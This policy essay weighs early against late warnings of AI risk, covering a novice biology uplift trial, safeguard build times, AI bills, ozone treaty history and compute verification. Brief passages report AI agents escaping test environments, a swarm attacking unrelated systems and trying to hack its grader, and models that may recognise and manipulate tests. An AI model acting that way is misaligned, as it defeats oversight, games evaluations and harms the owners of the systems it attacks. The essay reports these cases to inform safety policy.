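A written plan leaves out most of what makes laboratory work difficult. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with only eight participants, in which Claude gave no detectable help. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. Anthropic then helped sponsor a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

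The results came out in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 people could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series from the start and GPT-5 from August. The models ran without safety filters.

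The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

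The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with it succeeded and 55.3% of those without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI got at least slightly further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. People with AI had particular trouble assembling DNA, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

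Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the chance of success or considerably increased it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

Low completion rates were the trial's biggest weakness. The researchers had expected about 19% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That is its hit rate as a warning system for a doubling, and its false-alarm rate was at most about 5% by the usual statistical standard. Someone who gave a doubling a 50% probability before the trial should lower it only to about 40% after learning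 that the result was not significant. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the probability should fall from 50% to 22%.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials secretly or combine the tasks into one project. But it may have understated the danger, because a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use AI better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

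### A false alarm, or a sound precaution?

The alarm of 2025 was probably false if it meant that current models could turn novices into capable weapon makers. Even the top of the range for a typical task, 2.62, is below the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable for written plans, although the two ratios measure different things. The weaker claim that the models might give novices some useful help is fairly likely to be true, since the combined analysis of the trial puts the probability of a positive effect on a typical task at about 85%. The case would not yet count as a false alarm by Hansen and Tickner's high-confidence standard.

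The decision has to be judged by what the companies knew in mid-2025. Suppose, for illustration, that the filters cost a company and its users $100 million a year, that an AI-assisted pandemic would cost $1 trillion, and that filters would prevent half of such attacks. The filters would then be worth their cost if the yearly probability of an attack without them were above one in 5,000. A company that saw a 20% chance that its model gave novices significant help would reach that threshold only if it also believed that such help, if real, had at least a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to an attack within a year.

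Nobody has measured that last probability, and people who expect very few attackers to try could reasonably put it lower. But the filters were easy to remove, and both companies would learn from running them. Fortune reports that an OpenAI employee publicly said releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible". That seems a fair judgement about cheap filters, but withholding the models for a year would be much harder to defend on the same evidence.

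Waiting for the precise evidence would have been a poor alternative. The trial ended three months after Opus 4 launched, and its results appeared almost nine months after the launch. If capabilities double every four months, the best models by then were nearly five times as capable as those in the trial. A company that waited for laboratory proof before each decision would always get that proof only after it had replaced the models tested.

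Later models have also made the trial less reassuring. Errors with genetic sequences were a serious obstacle for its participants, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make fewer of them. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports another virology trial in which average scores ranged from 27% in the control group to 68% with that model. People who used it made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for users of the older Claude Opus 4.6. The laboratory trial is a reason not to treat such scores as evidence of success in the laboratory, but its result cannot be assumed to hold for models that make fewer mistakes.

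Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. In its July 2026 policy, it instead promises to maintain or improve them. The more likely explanation is that newer models made the original worry more plausible, though Anthropic may have kept the precaution after the reason for it had gone. If the first explanation is right, the early warning was valuable mostly as a hedge, because the filters were already working when stronger models arrived.

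### Which safeguards can wait for a late warning

Filters suit late warnings better than most safeguards do. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that adjusting an existing filter can often take one to ten days, while a new defence against a more fundamental weakness takes weeks to months. The table applies the formula to build times like these, again with tests every two months and a capability that doubles every four months. The three-year build time for security is an assumption.

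| Safeguard | Build time | Alert level, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting an existing filter | 1–10 days | 67–70% |
| Building a first system of filters | At least 7 months | 21% or lower |
| Protecting model weights from states | Years (3 assumed) | 0.14% |
| Solving alignment | Unknown | Cannot be calculated |

At 67%, a company can test a model that already has most of the dangerous capability and get a fairly precise answer. At 0.14%, the model is so far from dangerous that testing it shows almost nothing about the danger, so the alert has to come from an ambiguous forecast. Long build times therefore force companies to rely on early warnings, however good their tests become.

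Security against theft by a state is the clearest example. The controls that Anthropic switched on in 2025 were mainly meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. About a week before the launch, Anthropic amended its policy so that the required standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It called this a minor revision, but the change also shows that a company can narrow a requirement when a deadline arrives before the safeguard is complete. In July 2026 the company still described protection against the best-resourced attackers as "moonshot R&D".

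Anthropic recommends protection against top-tier states once AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, or can replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic is already close to the first condition, so the warning may already have come, though the estimate's wide range leaves this uncertain. A company that received such a warning without the security in place could still keep the weights on fewer machines, restrict staff access or decide not to train the next model. But it could not put in place within a few months security measures that take several years to build, and it could not undo a theft of the weights.

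Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, and nobody knows how long it will take. A late warning can prompt a company to monitor a model more closely or restrict what the model is allowed to do. It can also justify a pause, but how much that helps depends on how productive safety research is during the pause. Late warnings may also be less precise here than for biology. Anthropic notes that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, so a reassuring result could mean that a model is safe or that it has recognised the test.

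## Regulation

Anthropic can often adjust an existing filter within ten days, but lawmakers usually need years to pass a law, and regulators need more time to implement it. A precise warning a few months ahead therefore comes too late for a new law, while a law based on an earlier, vague warning may target the wrong danger.

### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act became law in August 2024. Bans on a few uses of AI took effect in February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, followed in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers for another year. Most of the rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to start in August 2026. In November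 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The high-risk rules would then start about seven years after the Commission first proposed the Act.

The United States has no comparable federal law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

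*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

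| Stage | EU AI Act | SAFE AI Act, if it passes in early 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First text | April 2021 | Outline in November 2026, draft by early December |
| Becomes law | August 2024 | Early 2027 |
| First effects | February 2025 | Emergency orders to halt a model, almost at once |
| Main duties | August 2025 for general-purpose models; August 2026 for most high-risk systems, or December 2027 under the proposed delay | Mid-2028, after 18 months |

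Even if the draft became law in early 2027, which is optimistic with only one Republican sponsor, most of it would take effect after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. Other forecasts leave much more time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, cites prediction markets and computing-based models with central estimates in the 2030s, and a large survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047. The survey deserves less weight than the newer forecasts because it dates from 2023 and its median was 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. A law that takes effect after the first very capable systems arrive can still be useful, since the danger they pose will continue, but it can't prevent an early theft or accident.

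The formula for companies' alert levels shows how early Congress would need to act. If a dangerous capability doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months. A law whose main measures start 18 months after it passes would therefore have to pass while the best models had only about 4% of the dangerous level, when the evidence of danger would mostly be ambiguous forecasts. If the main measures started after six months, the figure would be 35%.

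Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. They can move faster after a shock. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte wanted to override state AI laws for three years. That summer, AI agents escaped from their test environments in a series of incidents, and by December none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Governments can also act without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But a later president can revoke such orders.

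As with the swine flu programme, an early start matters most for work that nobody can speed up later, such as hiring and training AI inspectors.

### Arguments for acting before the evidence is clear

Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that governments should act early because preparing too much seems far less harmful than preparing too little. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and governments may respond chaotically. If it arrives only in 2050, governments that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for evaluators, technical experts and monitoring, which would be useful anyway.

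A second argument comes from complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts. Kolt and colleagues say that when harm spreads through connected systems, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the harm from early intervention often just adds up. Suppose a suspected flaw in widely used AI software, if real, does 1 unit of damage at first, and the damage doubles every month until the government restricts the software. The restrictions do 2 units of harm a month. Waiting six months for proof avoids 12 units of harm from restrictions, but lets the damage from a real flaw grow to 64. Acting at once is better if the probability that the flaw is real exceeds 19%. If proof takes a year, the threshold falls to 0.6%.

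The argument is persuasive for dangers that spread this way, such as a flaw in software that runs hospitals and banks. It is weaker for an AI system with few connections to other systems, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. Their example of early intervention is also modest, with a regulator requiring extra guardrails after seeing interim test results. The harm from a broader rule might compound too. If it drives small developers out of the market, the remaining companies gain more influence over the next rule.

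A third argument concerns the motives of people who ask for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for better evidence to delay regulation. That history is a good reason to check who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that the evidence on AI is already sufficient. The paper's less controversial proposal is that the first AI rules should produce evidence, so that officials who want more have a way to get it.

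### Arguments for restraint

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against drastic early rules. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when inventions come quickly. They favour resilience, meaning a society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They also want policy to reduce uncertainty, for example by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI.

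Adoption figures offer this view some support. According to the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published in December 2026, only 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, though that share had more than doubled since 2023. But slow adoption gives little protection against dangers that begin inside an AI company, such as agents escaping from their test environments, as happened in 2026.

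Early rules can also do harm that is hard to see. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can bear more easily than startups, barriers to open-source development, restrictions on AI tools that defenders need, and research that never happens. Nobody can count abandoned inventions, so politicians may underestimate these harms compared with those of a vivid disaster.

The EU's AI Act shows that starting a law early can be a good hedge, even when finishing it early would leave it designed for the wrong form of danger. The Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, largely after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The early start helped because they could amend a draft instead of starting over. But if they had finished the law in early 2022, they would have had to reopen it almost at once.

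The OECD article presents a guide for policymakers, which three researchers developed with support from the Canadian AI institute Mila. The guide proposes that governments rely less on estimates of probability and damage, which are unreliable for many AI risks, and instead reduce vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and stay able to adapt as they learn. Offline backups for hospitals, for instance, help after an AI-assisted attack, an ordinary attack or a software failure, so officials do not need to know which will come.

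This approach works best for harm that a society can survive and repair, and offers less protection against a permanent loss of control over AI. Officials who follow it must still choose which vulnerabilities to fix first, which requires at least a rough idea of probability and damage. They must also still act early, because measures such as replacing the grid's control software take years.

### Does the asymmetry cover costly rules?

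Sarma and colleagues note that the asymmetry argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution. Whether it does depends on what counts as preparation. The version they describe compares the harm from a disaster with the low cost of evaluators, experts and monitoring. It doesn't include the cost of licensing or of slowing development, so it can't by itself justify either.

In this invented example, an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a government is considering three measures. The last column applies the cost-loss rule.

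| Measure | Cost per year | Share of the loss prevented | Worth adopting above a yearly probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing capacity | $0.5 billion | 5% | 1% |
| Licensing | $20 billion | 20% | 10% |
| Limits on capability growth | $150 billion | 50% | 30% |

A government that puts the probability at 5% should build testing capacity but adopt neither of the other measures. If it thinks the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the thresholds fall to 0.1%, 1% and 3%, and all three measures seem worthwhile. Supporters of costly rules therefore need to argue that a disaster is likely or that its losses would be very large, because it isn't enough that a disaster is worse than an unnecessary rule.

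The measures also overlap, so an argument that justifies the first precaution may not justify adding later ones. If testing and emergency powers already prevent part of the harm, licensing might prevent only another 10% of the loss instead of 20%, which would double its threshold to 20%.

An ambiguous warning can justify a costly rule if the harm would be irreversible and the rule can be repealed. An expiry date makes the rule easier to end, because its supporters must persuade lawmakers to renew it. But the date also gives companies a reason to wait for the rule to lapse instead of investing in compliance.

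### Which warning justifies which step

The bills and proposals of 2026 contain five main kinds of step, which differ in cost, in how easily a government can undo them and in how good a warning they need.

| Step | Cost | How easy to undo | Warning that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Low | Easy | None beyond what people already know |
| Government testing capacity | Low, but slow to build | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild | Early and ambiguous |
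| Emergency powers | Low until the government uses them | Easy if each order is short | Early and ambiguous to create them; more precise to use them |
| Licensing | Moderate to high | Hard once an agency and large companies depend on it | Good evidence that current or coming models are dangerous |
| Limits on capability growth | High | Easy to lift, but lost time and lost leads do not return | Evidence that progress is outrunning safeguards, before the danger itself is certain |

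Reporting duties are the easiest to justify, because they improve every later warning. Casper and colleagues want such measures as a first step towards regulation, while Narayanan and Kapoor want them partly to avoid regulating without evidence. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety. The database is the cheapest of its four proposals. The other three depend on it, because insurers cannot price AI risks without data on how often harm occurs and how large it is.

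A database has no entries for disasters that have never happened. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggest estimating the cost of such disasters in advance, following an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. Every year the Treasury describes an attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced an estimate of more than $240 billion. The terrorism programme costs only $4–7 million a year.

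Such an exercise would help estimate L, the loss in the cost-loss rule, but would not reduce the uncertainty about p, the probability. It might also be least reliable for the largest disasters, in which one failure causes others around the world. Carpenter and colleagues accept this problem but point out that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in late 2001. CSIS makes a less encouraging comparison with cyber insurance, a market that took about 20 years to mature. A government could still run a scenario exercise without waiting for a working insurance market, and the price is low enough to justify one without a new warning.

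Testing capacity costs more and takes longer to build, because a government needs skilled staff and access to models before release. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities, which means governments must be able to detect those capabilities. They recommend planning for the shorter plausible timelines, since little is wasted if evaluators start work too early. The bills differ on who should do the testing. The SAFE draft would have the government do it, while the other two bills rely on independent organisations. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) had asked the Senate in a coalition letter to make independent audits mandatory. Independent testers may be quicker to set up, but a government without its own experts would struggle to judge their work.

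Some policies can start later. Sarma and colleagues think that support for displaced workers can respond to measured job losses and wages, but they add that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes take years to build. A government could set up these programmes now and decide how much to spend on them when the losses appear.

### Emergency powers and licences

An emergency power is a hedging action, and its value depends on what triggers it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers and that Politico obtained. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a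 cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The trigger requires little damage, but the danger must be imminent. Suppose that holding back a model for three months would cost $5 billion and prevent a possible loss of $1 trillion. By the cost-loss rule, the delay is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 0.5%. Few courts would call a danger imminent if its probability was 1%, so the draft would probably forbid the delay even when it was worth twice its cost. In effect, the draft would let the government act only on a late precise warning.

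Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The worry behind a strict trigger for blocking a model is reasonable, since officials who can act on a vague suspicion could use that power to punish a company they dislike. A graded power would address both concerns. Officials could order a halt of a few weeks on moderate evidence, but would need much stronger evidence, and perhaps a court's approval, to extend it.

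Sarma and colleagues are cautious about "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI systems have passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none changed policy dramatically, because people disputed what each one meant. They prefer triggers that make governments reassess their plans, such as AI that completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research. A duty to reassess is easier to agree on than an automatic ban. But governments still need time to decide how to respond after the trigger, so this approach suits slow dangers better than fast ones.

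Licensing requires stronger evidence than an emergency power does, because companies must comply for every model, including the safe ones. AISI's tests and the security flaws that Mythos found may already justify licensing to prevent cyberattacks, but they are much weaker grounds for licensing every kind of advanced AI. A licence that applies only to a few of the largest developers does little harm to startups, at least until startups can build equally capable models.

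Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, it would add less cost than introducing licences from scratch. Its main effect would be to make the system harder for a future president to drop, which is good or bad depending on whether licensing works.

### Limits on capability growth

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive publicly supported slowing progress across the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears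 that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

These warnings are more specific than the ones behind the 2023 call for a pause, but they leave open whether such an attack will happen. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. He compares studying the risks of that period's weak models to learning human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". He thinks current models show many of the relevant faults, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

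This is a good argument against pausing in response to an early warning, and it fits the finding that delay helps only if safety research is productive. But it is weak against the other early steps. If Congress had started work on testing capacity and emergency powers in 2023, both could have been ready by the time Amodei called for slower progress.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make companies wait 60–90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

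If a company brought a new model into its research every four months and made no progress during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and a 60–90 day wait by 50–75%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the old model. Such a wait is relatively easy to reverse, because the safety tests done during it would show whether the extra time was useful, and a government could shorten the wait if it wasn't.

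Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic is winning the race. Making every company wait equally long could help the leader keep its lead. This is a reason for the government to set the limit, which Amodei's legislative proposal would allow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", but agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

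Amodei's dates leave little time for any of these laws. His period of 6–12 months from September 2026 ends by September 2027, but most of the SAFE AI Act would start in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it within weeks. Only its emergency orders could come in time. Until a law takes effect, limits on growth depend on the White House and on the companies' own promises, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

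## International agreements

A national law covers only the companies within one government's reach, so a government that slows its own developers may fear that rivals abroad will overtake them. An international agreement could reduce that fear, but it usually takes longer than any other response. States have to agree that a danger exists, negotiate a text, ratify it and find ways to check that the others comply. No higher authority can overrule a state that delays any of these steps.

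### How long treaties take

| Agreement | Formal talks | From signing or adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests) | October 1958 to August 1963 | 2 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 to July 1968 | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 to January 1993 | 4 years 3 months |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 to December 1987, with a break | 6 months |
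| Vienna Convention (ozone) | January 1982 to March 1985 | 3 years 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 to September 1987 | 15 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 to September 1996 | Still not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | April 1995 to December 1997 | 7 years 2 months |

These figures understate the usual delay because they leave out the years of argument before formal talks began and cover only talks that produced a treaty.

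The Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how quickly states can conclude an agreement if they have prepared. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text in less than two weeks. They had been discussing a ban on and off for almost five years and knew that they could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance.

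### From a hypothesis to a ban on CFCs

The ozone treaties are the best-known case of states acting on an early warning and tightening their response as the evidence improved. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about CFCs, chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

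Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, and estimates of the eventual loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated about 16% in 1979 but only 2–4% in 1984. Anyone waiting for the evidence to settle would have become less worried during those years, just before the danger became obvious.

The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and talks on a treaty began in 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to restrict sprays too, while the European Community preferred a cap on production. They could not agree, so in the Vienna Convention of March 1985 governments promised only to cooperate on research, monitoring and sharing information. They also decided to resume talks on CFCs and aim for a protocol, a further treaty under the convention, in 1987.

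Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had also recorded low values, but the processing software had flagged them as possible errors. The discovery of this "ozone hole" proved that the loss was real but did not establish its cause, and some scientists suspected air movements or solar activity.

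In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it from mid-1998. About two weeks after the signing, scientists announced strong evidence from research flights over Antarctica that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. Governments had therefore agreed to the first binding cuts while the evidence was still partly ambiguous.

Once the evidence was precise, governments went much further. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. The Montreal Protocol made this easier because a two-thirds majority of its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. These changes bind all members after about six months, without further ratification.

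The Vienna Convention probably made the Montreal Protocol easier to negotiate. Formal talks on the protocol took nine months, compared with more than three years for the convention, and negotiators began with a procedure, a target date and a good idea of each other's positions. But alarm about the ozone hole and the prospect of substitutes for CFCs also made agreement easier, and DuPont, the largest producer, had supported international limits since 1986. A reasonable guess is that the convention saved a year or two of preparation but did not create the will to act.

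Climate policy supports the reading that a framework convention helps states respond faster only if they want to respond. Governments signed a similar convention on climate in 1992, but the first binding emissions cuts, under the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

### How AI differs from CFCs

CFCs had a limited range of uses, and industry could find substitutes for most of those uses. A state that gave up CFCs also did not have to worry that a rival would use them to defeat it. AI has uses throughout the economy, and armed forces want it for the same abilities that make it dangerous.

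AI also advances much faster. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after the announcement of the ozone hole. A capability that doubles every four months would grow 128-fold in that time.

Cheating is also harder to detect. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air far from any factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Training an AI model leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar contrast with nuclear weapons, for which trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. No equivalent method can yet show that an AI system will cause harm.

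A small number of companies make the advanced chips AI needs, which is a useful similarity to CFCs. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which gave them a reason to join. Restricting access to chips could work the same way, but perhaps not for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that chip production is becoming less concentrated, and that the time left may be about as long as it would take to develop the necessary controls.

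### What has to exist before a precise warning

Engineers cannot replace millions of chips in a few weeks, even if fear can speed up negotiations. The slowest parts of verification therefore have to begin while the warning is still ambiguous.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks on projects that use thousands of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure signals such as power use. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These three are the closest to ready, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

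*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most detailed estimates of build times. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds methods for enforcing US export controls that could also help monitor an international agreement.

| Method | Estimated time before it is useful | Source |
|---|---|---|
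| Inspectors count chips in data centres and install cameras | None, if states grant access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Short | Baker and colleagues |
| Checks on where exported chips are and who uses them | About 1 year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| Inferring what chips are doing from power use and data traffic | Under 2 years, plus months to years to make the equipment | Scher and Thiergart |
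| Secure processors added to existing chips | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with built-in security | 2–5 years, including time to spread | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips that measure their own computing | 1.5–4 years to develop, then about 4 to spread | Ansari |

With a year's precise warning, states starting from nothing could use only the first three methods with any confidence. Scher and Thiergart estimate that if chip makers started work now, new secure chips would be in wide use between late 2028 and late 2031. Ansari cites a longer estimate, of between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The estimates cover somewhat different designs, and all are rough because nobody has built such a system.

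Chips already in use are a further problem. If every chip made from today on had the security features, and the world's AI computing power doubled every year while the old chips stayed in service, the old chips would provide only 6% of the total after four years. But Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 8,100 chips to train today would take only 100 in four years, so a small stock of untracked chips could then be more dangerous than a large one is now.

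A registry of existing chips is urgent. An inspector can confirm today that a company still has the chips it bought last year, but those chips will be much harder to trace after several resales. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments start by requiring large computing providers to report where their data centres are.

Inspectors need preparation too. In the four years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, a preparatory commission recruited and trained staff. For AI, states would also have to agree on what inspectors may see, because the models and code that inspectors need to check are among a company's most valuable secrets.

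Several imperfect checks can be fairly reliable in combination. If each of the six layers independently caught 40% of violations, together they would catch 95%, and the three that rely on people would catch 78%. False alarms also accumulate. If each layer independently raised a false alarm about an innocent state 5% of the time, at least one of the six would do so 26% of the time. Ansari notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use, so negotiators cannot yet tell how often such a system would cause a crisis by mistake. Baker and colleagues suggest a graded response to ambiguous findings, starting with requests for clarification, then closer inspections or a temporary halt at the suspected site.

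A violator will look for the weakest point in the inspections. If inspectors caught 95% of false reports about known data centres but found only 30% of hidden data centres, they would catch a careful violator about 30% of the time.

The layers that are ready may also weaken. Whistleblowing works because many people take part in a large AI project. Baker and colleagues counted between 287 and 1,254 named contributors for three leading models, but they point out that automation could reduce these numbers. If AI replaces most human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, fewer people will be able to report violations just as violations become more dangerous. Builders, maintenance staff and managers would still have some information, but they would know less about what the AI was doing.

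Verification research is a cheap hedge compared with the alternatives. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024 and another $2–10 million expected for related work in 2025. They estimated that replacing four million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that the research could help people evade the checks or be put to harmful uses. But without tested methods, negotiators may have to choose between trusting a rival and having no agreement.

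### How rivals read a warning

When a warning is vague, each country may suspect the other of calling for a slowdown for its own advantage, either to protect a lead or to catch up. Baker and colleagues describe both the United States and China backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind, amid discussion in China that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

A precise warning removes some of this doubt but doesn't necessarily make states more cautious. Suppose the leading country is considering a pause. If its rival pauses too, the leader gains 30 units from the reduced danger. If the rival continues, the danger remains and the leader loses 20 units of advantage. Pausing is worthwhile if

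30q > 20(1 − q), or q > 0.4

where q is the probability that the rival will also pause. The table shows how a precise warning could change this threshold. The last column assumes that inspectors catch half of all violations early enough for the leader to resume without any loss.

| What the leader learns | Threshold for q without verification | Threshold for q with verification |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.40 | 0.25 |
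| The shared danger is twice as great | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| The advantage from leading is three times as great | 0.67 | 0.50 |

News that AI may escape everyone's control makes a pause easier to justify, while news that AI would be a decisive weapon makes it harder. Many precise warnings contain both messages. When AISI reported that two models could break into a hardened network, it warned defenders but also told every military and intelligence service what such models could do for them.

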